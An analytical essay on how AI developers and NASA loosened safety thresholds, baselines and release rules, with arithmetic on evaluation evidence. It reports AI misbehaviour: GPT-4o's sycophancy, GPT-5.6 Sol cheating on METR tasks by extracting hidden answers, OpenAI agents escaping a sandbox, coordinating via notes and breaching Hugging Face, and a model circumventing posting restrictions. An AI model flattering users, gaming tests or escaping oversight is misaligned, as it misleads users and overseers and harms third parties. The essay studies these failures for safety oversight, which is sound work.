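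Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. Testers who felt that something was off had no score to compare with the A/B test results.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had just trained the model to earn such ratings. A model that flatters people should do well on them. Some of the measured gain therefore probably came from the behavior that the testers disliked, though the company thought it was weighing that gain against a vague doubt.

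By the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception and reliability as well as personality. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight and publish known limitations with each update, even small ones.

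Gains can still justify accepting a failure. The invented candidate that stops giving dangerous advice on drug doses is a fair example, as long as the company has measured dosing advice and sycophancy separately and can't ship the improvement without the sycophancy. It also matters who benefits. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced more accurate answers and fewer needless caveats, which most users would notice every day. In a health test, the model scored 10.1 points lower than its predecessor on when to seek more context before referring someone for emergency care. Few users need that on any given day, and they may not be the ones who benefit from the smoother conversation.

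### Releases after the promise

Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. These tests come closer to GPT‑4o's sycophancy problem than single prompts do. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.952 to 0.992. The system card has no score for sycophancy itself, though OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

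Self-harm scores, by contrast, fell from 0.923 to 0.895 on the standard test and from 0.920 to 0.911 in the simulated conversations. OpenAI released the model, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments and would investigate why the offline and online results differed. In May it gave much the same reason for accepting lower emotional reliance scores in GPT-5.5 Instant. It also said those declines were not statistically significant, and again promised to investigate the disparities.

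As in April 2025, online results outweighed a warning from before the launch. The 2026 check was much better, because OpenAI looked for harmful answers, whereas the online evidence in 2025 was that people liked the model. The strength of the 2026 check depends on how many conversations about self-harm the experiments contained, which OpenAI doesn't report. Such conversations are a small part of normal use, so a trial could easily miss a moderate increase, just as 500 prompts could miss a rise from 4% to 6%.

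OpenAI has kept other parts of the promise more visibly. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety evaluations for an update to an existing ChatGPT model, including the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. OpenAI also sometimes holds a model back, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outsiders still find it hard to tell what would stop a release. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from four developers and found that the weaker ones gave polished conclusions without showing enough of the decision rule behind them. The tables in the two Instant cards have the same gap. OpenAI publishes a score of 0.703 for gore and 0.895 for self-harm, but not the score at which it would have withheld either model.

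## Changed thresholds, measures and baselines

People outside a company can't notice a change to a limit it never published. When an organisation has written its rule down, a reader can compare the old version with the new one. The organisation may have changed the number, what counts as a failure, what it compares the result with, or what happens after a failure. The invented chat company could have made any of these changes.

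A new threshold is easy to notice because anyone who reads the rule can see the number. If a team changes what counts as a failure, the limit on failures can stay at 5% while the scores look better without any improvement in the product. When each release is compared with the previous version, the change is harder to notice because the standard shifts every time without anyone editing the rule. If a company turns a block into a warning, its scores remain comparable with the old ones, but a bad score no longer stops a release.

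### Cracks in turbine blades

The shuttle's main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman examined their history to find out whether NASA had treated other parts the way it had treated the O-rings. He found a close parallel in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump.

NASA seems to have begun with a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule. Under that rule, an engine could be certified for a given running time only if two sample engines each ran twice that long without failing. NASA expected to certify for 10 missions, so each sample would have needed to last for 20. But crews replaced pumps and other large parts so often that NASA began applying the rule to components instead of whole engines. It also stopped insisting on 10 missions, though at this point it still kept the factor of two.

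Then inspectors found cracks in the blades. High power shortens a blade's life, so engineers converted running times to equivalent seconds at full power, counting two seconds at Challenger's usual power level as one. The earliest cracks appeared at 1,375 equivalent seconds. Feynman thought the spirit of the old rule was to run an engine for only half as long as the shortest-lived samples, or about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. A mission took about 500 seconds, or roughly 250 on the converted scale, so NASA's limit allowed about five and a half missions instead of fewer than three.

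NASA defended dropping the factor of two by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Half of that is 1,900 seconds, so NASA argued that a limit of 1,375 was conservative. Feynman pointed out that two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack that inspectors saw at 1,375 seconds could also have formed earlier, since the last inspection that found none was at 1,100 seconds. Some later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds, and about two-thirds of the blade sets that ran past 1,375 seconds had cracks. A lower limit would have been inconvenient because one of Challenger's engines was going to be very close to 1,375 seconds by the end of its flight.

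Another change made the number matter less. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure, but officials now proposed to count only a blade that had broken right through. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Under the proposal, workers would replace any blade found to be cracked, and an engine with no cracks could safely fly another mission because a new crack would need time to grow. This made cracks a maintenance matter, as foam damage would become in 1990.

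Feynman conceded that this "may in fact be true". Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and none had broken. But three engines are little evidence of how fast the worst crack can grow, and he wrote that the shuttle engine met none of the conditions under which the FAA might allow for crack growth. Depending on how failure was defined, the same test history now included either no failures or failures in about two out of three of the sets that had run past the limit. NASA may also have found a remedy by then. It had changed the blades' shape, hammered their surface with small shot and added insulation, and the new blades had not cracked so far.

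### Each version compared with the last

The invented company's current model fails on 20 of 500 prompts. Suppose the company drops its 5% limit and requires only that an update not be significantly worse than the version it replaces, which means a z no higher than 1.96. It could then release this series:

| Version | Failures in 500 | Rate | z against previous version | z against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
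| 1 | 20 | 4% | | |
| 2 | 30 | 6% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 40 | 8% | 1.24 | 2.66 |
| 4 | 50 | 10% | 1.11 | 3.72 |

Every update passes, although version 4 fails two and a half times as often as version 1. Comparing each version with a *fixed baseline*, a reference result that stays the same from release to release, would have stopped version 3. The rule also gets looser as the model gets worse. Scores vary more by chance at higher failure rates, so ten additional failures become weaker evidence of a real decline. If every update were as bad as the rule allows, failures would rise from 20 to 34, then 51, then 71, a failure rate of 14.2% after three releases.

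A better test of each step doesn't solve this. Suppose the company uses a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points and writes about 6,700 prompts. An update that is truly one point worse than a 4% model then has an 80% chance of passing, and a second update that is another point worse has roughly the same chance. Because the margin applies only to each step, the total decline over several updates can exceed it.

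If updates were as likely to improve a behaviour as to worsen it, many of the changes would cancel out. A chain of updates is dangerous when something keeps pushing the behaviour in the same direction. For sycophancy, user ratings are an obvious candidate, because they can reward agreeable answers in every round of training.

The share of bad answers in OpenAI's sexual content scores rose in each of the last two updates, from 6.0% to 19.4% overall, or 13.4 points. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant only with the model before it, which gives a rise of 5.1 points. It published all three scores, so readers can calculate the full rise, but it tested only the latest change for statistical significance.

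### Biocreep

Medical researchers use the term *biocreep* for a decline in treatment effectiveness over successive non-inferiority trials, which compare a new treatment with the standard one. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how this can happen when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials.

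According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the old drug's effect. They also set a margin based on how much loss is clinically acceptable, and researchers should use the narrower of the two margins. If three successive trials used only the 50% rule, each comparing a new drug with the previous one, the last drug could have as little as an eighth of the original effect.

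In well-run trials, such a chain should be rare. A treatment that is worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance of two such mistakes in a row is 1 in 1,600. But *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes how this protection weakens when patients don't stay on their assigned treatment. If 10% cross over to the other treatment and the researchers still count them in their original group, the chance of passing can rise to between 8% and 10%. At 10%, the chance of two mistakes in a row is 1 in 100.

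A new treatment passes a non-inferiority trial if its results are close enough to those of the standard treatment. When patients switch from their assigned treatment to the other one, the two groups' results become more alike, which makes it easier for a worse treatment to pass. Random grading errors can have the same effect in a comparison of two chat models, because they bring the measured failure rates closer together and make the worse model look closer to the better one.

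Those figures show what could happen, but *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins* examined registered and published trials and concluded that the margins researchers choose do not, on average, prevent treatment effects from degrading. An average can't identify which treatments have declined, but the finding suggests that setting a margin for each trial is not enough to prevent this decline.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends tying the margin at least partly to the trials that compared the original drug with a placebo. Researchers have to rely on those trials because they can't rerun them with the same patients. An AI company can keep its first model and run it on today's prompts, so it has less excuse for comparing each version only with the last.

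### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. The estimate changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on how cheating was treated.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

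METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

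Suppose a safety framework required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it by either of the other methods. A company could move the model across the threshold by changing how it scores cheating, while leaving the threshold at 40 hours.

How to count a run in which the model gets the answer through an exploit depends on what the gate is for. The model has not shown that it can do a week of engineering, so counting the run as a success overstates its ability. But it might have solved the task if the exploit had not been available, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. At a gate for cyberattacks, the exploit would itself be evidence of a dangerous skill.

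METR had chosen its standard method before this result and also published the results of the alternative methods, so readers can see how much the choice matters. It still had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It concluded that the model had not, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

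### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

Anthropic publishes past versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a log of changes, so outsiders can compare the wording. The policy began in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It links *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help people with basic training make biological weapons, to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

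In the 31 March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 (2025), which took effect on 14 May, covered only "basic insider risk". It excluded all state-compromised insiders and any "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 protections, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

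Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. The main weapons threat at this level was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and a jailbreak that works on nearly any request was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little risk. For models that could automate AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the model, which does not depend on theft.

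The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He argued that the excluded group might include much of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees could get such access. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes those employees may also weaken protection against outsiders. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had not met the March standard, since it would otherwise have had no reason to change it, but he allowed that it might have complied through expensive temporary measures.

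"Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic announced the change on its website, describing it as a minor revision. Its reasons are also weaker than they look. The argument that a jailbreak is more likely than theft applies equally to theft by criminal gangs, which the standard still covers. Only the point about the small number of employees is specific to insiders, and Anthropic gives no figure. The log also contains nothing learned between March and May that would explain why the exclusion was needed then.

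The March version had already dropped another commitment, to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic said the commitment added needless complexity because capabilities don't come grouped in neat levels. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article first published in the Substack newsletter Obsolete, alleged that the company had released Opus 4 without meeting requirements it had promised. By then the policy defined a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but it did not yet describe the ASL-4 safeguards such a model would need.

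### From a commitment to a recommendation

The biggest change to Anthropic's framework was to the consequences of failing to meet its requirements. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that it had the required ASL-3 safeguards, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". It could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If a model in training was as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

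Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the old policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. Anthropic kept other commitments, including at least ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological weapons thresholds.

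Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

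Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a real problem for any unilateral promise. Anthropic also said that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was not changing the rule to let through a particular model that had failed.

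A footnote in version 2.2 of the old policy had already addressed this problem. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. It therefore needed evidence about its rivals before it could relax its safeguards, whereas under version 3.0 it is not obliged to delay unless it has such evidence. The change matters because this evidence is hard to get, and Anthropic itself expects that it will often be unable to tell which situation applies.

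If a race is close and some competitors are careless, neither commitment applies. A critic can say that this is when the world would most want a developer to stop, though Anthropic would reply that stopping alone would then do the least good. The answer depends partly on whether a pause by one company would lead other companies or a government to act. The earlier versions aimed to set an example for other developers. A promise that depends on competitors sets a weaker example, and if every company adopts it, each can wait for the others.

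The new policy is stricter about explaining decisions. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway, the board and an external trust must approve the report. In April 2026 the company added that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the two commitments don't cover.

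### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research have changed even more often. One threshold in the 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, no longer included the threshold.

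In the meantime, the company had sensibly written a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage rather than rely on its own doubtful verdict. The policy would have required it to cover that subject if the model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 then introduced a separate threshold for models with plausible opportunities for serious sabotage. So removing the old threshold reduced protection less than one might assume from the dates.

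The higher research threshold survived with new wording:

| In force from | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Two years' growth in effective training compute within one year | The average rate from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 | Two years of AI progress within one year | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| July 2026 | AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research | Both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI |

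Effective training compute measures the combined effect of more computing power and better methods. Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year on average. Two years' growth in one year is therefore 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold. The July version still requires a doubling of the pace, but it replaces the average over a fixed period with the fastest pace sustained without AI's help, which the company has to estimate. If that pace had been 50-fold a year, for example, the threshold would be 50 × 50, or 2,500-fold.

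Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the July version, also settles a case that the older wording left open. Suppose new ideas become harder to find and progress would slow to half its pace, but AI tools keep it steady. AI would then account for half of all progress, and the threshold would still not be crossed. Anthropic argues that the trend may well just continue in this case, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the onset of runaway self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and nobody else has an agreed way to measure this either. But Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which gives it a lot of room to decide whether it has crossed its own threshold.

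In May 2026 the company also reworded its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, to match the threat better. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and it now covers models that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that significantly helps a team but can't replace such a specialist would cross the old threshold but not the new one.

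### When a revision is justified

People who change a rule before they know which products it will let through can't have chosen it for the result. NASA set the blade limit after it had found the cracks. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before it released the first model under that standard. But people often discover a faulty measure because of a bad result, as with the wrong answer key in the invented sycophancy test. Late changes therefore can't be banned altogether, though they need stronger justification than early ones.

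The evidence for changing a measure should be about the measure itself, and it should hold no matter which product failed. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Unlike the missed deadline, this is a reason to lengthen the interval, and other testers could check it against their own experience.

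At the same time, Anthropic dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and a threshold. It said that nobody could yet predict confidently how large a buffer was needed, and its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. These reasons are also evidence about the measure, but they could equally have supported a larger buffer. Anthropic now has a better principle for its safety roadmap, a public list of goals. It says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

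A company that revises a rule should also rescore old releases under it. Suppose the invented company drops its 60 hardest prompts, which brings the candidate down to 4.1%. If 9 of the current model's 20 failures were also on those prompts, it has 11 left in 440, or 2.5%. The candidate now passes the limit, but rescoring shows that it is still worse than the model it would replace. Rescoring also exposes a chain of baselines, which a review of rule changes would miss because the rule never changed.

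The equivalent for a safety framework is to judge the same release under both the old and the new wording. Anthropic could have stated whether the security around Claude Opus 4 met the March standard as well as the May one. That would have either answered Greenblatt's suspicion or shown readers that the release met the standard only because the wording had changed.

An organisation that revises its rules in good faith should be as ready to tighten them as to loosen them. NASA set its blade limit at the time of the earliest crack it knew of. When experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds, NASA should have lowered the limit to match, but Feynman mentions no such reduction.

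Anthropic has tightened its policy in several places. In March 2025 it added the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the external trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But most of the tightening concerns oversight, or capabilities its models had not reached. It loosened a testing deadline it had missed, a security standard it was about to need, and a research threshold it could no longer confidently rule out. The new sabotage threshold is an exception to this pattern. The pattern could have an honest explanation, because a company learns most about a rule when it first has to follow it, but then it should sometimes learn that the rule was too weak.

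## What a run of uneventful launches proves

People who want to renew a waiver or keep a loosened limit often argue that the last release went out the same way and nothing happened. Feynman found that NASA's flight reviewers repeatedly accepted this argument and so let obvious weaknesses through. A safe flight is evidence of safety, but usually much weaker evidence than people think.

### Twenty-four safe flights

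Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If every flight had the same chance of loss, p, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − p)^24. This falls to 5% when p is about 11.7%, so at the usual 95% confidence the record ruled out only loss rates above roughly 12%, or about one flight in eight.

Dividing 3 by the number of safe flights gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. By this rule, NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to show that the loss rate was below 1%. Its managers put the rate at 1 in 100,000. Showing that it was that low would have taken about 300,000 safe flights, or one a day for about 820 years.

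According to Feynman, the working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. The flight record gave little reason to prefer the managers' estimate to the engineers'. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' estimate.

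A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of other rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk, but even at 1 in 50 per booster, a run of 24 safe flights would occur more than a third of the time. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

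### Small risks added together

Suppose a product launches with 20 tolerated anomalies, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The total risk is therefore about 18%, but a reviewer who considers the anomalies one at a time sees only a 1% risk in each case.

With an 18% risk per launch, a disaster would probably happen soon, since ten safe launches in a row would happen only 13% of the time. Smaller risks can go unnoticed much longer. If each of the 20 anomalies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 2% per launch, and 24 safe launches in a row would happen 62% of the time.

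If each of the shuttle's 829 Criticality 1 waivers had covered one part with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the risk of losing the vehicle would have been about 8% per flight. For the total risk to match the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, each part could have failed, on average, only once in 83 million flights.

These sums hold only if the risks are independent. The total is lower if several anomalies share a cause and tend to occur together, and higher if one anomaly makes another more dangerous, as when cold slowed the recovery of O-rings in a joint that already opened under pressure.

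### When past success counts

Past success is good evidence if the next launch will resemble the earlier ones. Thiokol based the shuttle's booster on the Titan III, which the Rogers Commission called one of the most reliable solid rockets ever produced, but the joints differed. On the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together, so the O-ring was not meant to take the brunt of the combustion pressure, though it could. On the shuttle, only putty protected the rings. The shuttle joint also had a longer tongue, to make room for a second ring, and it bent more easily. In 1979 staff at an O-ring manufacturer told Leon Ray that the gap in the shuttle joint was larger than any they had experience with.

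The shuttle's record had a similar limitation. Challenger launched with its joints 22 degrees colder than on any of the 24 previous flights. Thiokol's bench tests of cold rubber were better evidence about that launch than the earlier flights were, because the tests measured the effect of the one condition that had changed.

Knowing why the earlier launches succeeded also helps, because engineers can then tell which changes matter. The record needs to include past failures too. Feynman himself relied on past operation to estimate the reliability of the shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, with perhaps 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had evidently fixed many of the early faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Since a mission lasted about 500 seconds, that meant a risk of about 1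 in 500 per engine per mission. The estimate was rough, but it drew on a long history that included failures, and it allowed for faults that nobody had found yet.

Finally, a launch can go wrong without anybody noticing. If a company detects only one bad outcome in four, 24 launches without a reported problem are compatible with up to 47% of launches going wrong. Harm from a chat model is easier to miss than the loss of a shuttle. If a model encourages someone to stop taking a medicine, the company may not notice, and the user may even give the answer a thumbs-up.

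AI releases meet the requirement of similar conditions poorly, because developers change a model to make it behave differently. An older model's safe record is some evidence about behaviour that the new training left unchanged, but nobody knows which behaviour that is until they test the new model.

### The flights that came back undamaged

Reviewers can misread a flight record by looking only at the flights that had problems. Suppose a rocket has flown 30 times and come back with damaged seals 10 times, five after cold-weather launches and five after warm-weather ones. An engineer who studies only those 10 flights will probably conclude that temperature makes no difference.

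The rocket flew 6 times in cold weather and 24 times in warm weather. Seals were damaged on 5 of the 6 cold flights (83%) and 5 of the 24 warm ones (21%). If temperature had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The damaged flights alone don't show this difference, because half were cold and half were warm. It appears only when the 20 undamaged flights are included, 19 of which were warm.

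Managers might also underestimate the danger of damaged seals on the same rocket, because all ten flights with damage landed safely. By the same arithmetic as before, ten safe returns are compatible with a loss rate of up to 26% for such flights. Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. If nobody spins the cylinder again, the chance of being shot rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5, and the risk of failure might similarly rise for a part that wears.

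### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) OpenAI concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough dates to compare what the agents did with what the staff knew.

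| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training runs, agents tried to reach the internet, left each other notes on an internal software service, and by 26 May had got online | Around 26 May, one team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June–4 July | In a hacking test, agents took administrator control of the same service | An alert came on 27 June; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run was not required |
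| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents brought the service down | On 5 July responders found the takeover and took the service offline; they blocked the known routes, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents found another flaw, got online again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–20 July | On 19 July, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI had an alert on 19 July, linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and stopped the tests |
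| 23–25 July | | OpenAI shut down work with the family of models involved, then stopped all training and use of the main one |

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an earlier pause involving a different, unreleased model built to work on one task for very long periods. Employees had told the model to share some results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website. After this and other episodes, OpenAI paused employees' use of the model, added safeguards and restored limited access.

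According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed the model's misbehaviour at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, it celebrated a mathematical result by the same model without mentioning the misbehaviour. Before the disclosure, an outsider counting public incidents would have found none for May.

Even the scale of the July attack was unclear for weeks. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people had assumed one or two agents were responsible until METR's review in August found about 700.

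### What staff could have known

The people on call on 27 June did not have the table's later rows, which make the disaster easy to see coming. Their alert was about a scan of the internal network, and agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so many such alerts could be harmless. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had looked into and how many had come to nothing, because studying only the alerts that preceded a breach repeats the mistake of studying only the damaged seals.

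Beyond what was in the alert, the responders had found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Another team had seen both messages and forbidden internet access a month earlier, which should have made the June activity look less routine. But OpenAI says that even in the first week of July, the leaders of incident response did not realise that the message board existed or how much it mattered. The warning signs were spread across teams, much as Vaughan's theory of structural secrecy predicts.

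The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then responders knew that agents had taken over the service through a flaw its maker had not known about. They blocked that flaw and took away the login credentials that new runs had shared. These fixes were not enough, because agents had been looking for ways out since May and the long-running model had shown that a persistent agent could find one. Nobody could have known on 7 July that there was a second unknown flaw, but responders already had reason to expect the agents to look for one.

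OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse, but a monitor that doesn't intervene need not affect the score. OpenAI later ran its products' automatic review system on some of the July runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

A stopping rule written in advance would have made these decisions easier to judge. Suppose OpenAI had decided in April that any unauthorised internet access would halt the runs involved until someone had explained it. The team's observation in late May would have triggered the rule, whether or not anyone foresaw an attack. But such a rule would also halt harmless runs, and the published dates don't show how many.

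OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the period around the attack, so their review can't establish what staff should have done in May.

### A quiet few weeks

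On the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it also reported in a post about the long-running model that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access several weeks before. The breach doesn't contradict this claim, which concerned a different model that employees were using under a new monitor. But the post doesn't give the number of sessions in those weeks, so readers can't calculate what failure rate this record rules out.

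The better evidence in the post is a test of the new monitor. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing.

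Low severity may be the right grade, since the damage would have been confined to one machine. But the safeguards didn't cause the timeout, so it shouldn't count in their favour. A better way to grade a near miss is by what would have happened if the command had worked.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach *iterative deployment*. It puts systems into use, finds out what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. The history of the long-running model is a good argument for this approach, because employees saw failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The tests missed them partly because some failures only became apparent over a long series of steps, each of which could look acceptable even when the overall result was something nobody would have approved.

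OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which it had been bad at. OpenAI reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a developer should start with limited access, watch closely and be able to stop. The company did stop in this case, which set back its own research somewhat. Transformer reports that an employee who posts as roon said this boded well for safety.

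David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, twelve in all, and the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework*. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He says the company fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. According to NDTV Profit, he argues that iterative deployment inherently allows occasional failures, whose consequences could become more serious as models become more capable.

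Arithmetic supports the second part of his argument. Suppose each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, and the harm from such a failure doubles with every new model. Over twelve launches, the chance of at least one failure is 46%. The expected harm from the twelfth launch alone is slightly greater than from the first eleven combined, so a clean record up to that point comes from launches where less was at stake. To keep the expected harm constant, the company would have to halve the failure rate with each launch, and showing that it had done so would take twice as many uneventful trials as the time before.

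In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra supports this claim. The pauses of July 2026 are weaker evidence, because OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong, in one case after its agents had broken into another company. Stopping in time also depends on OpenAI knowing how much it can safely manage, and in early July it misjudged that.

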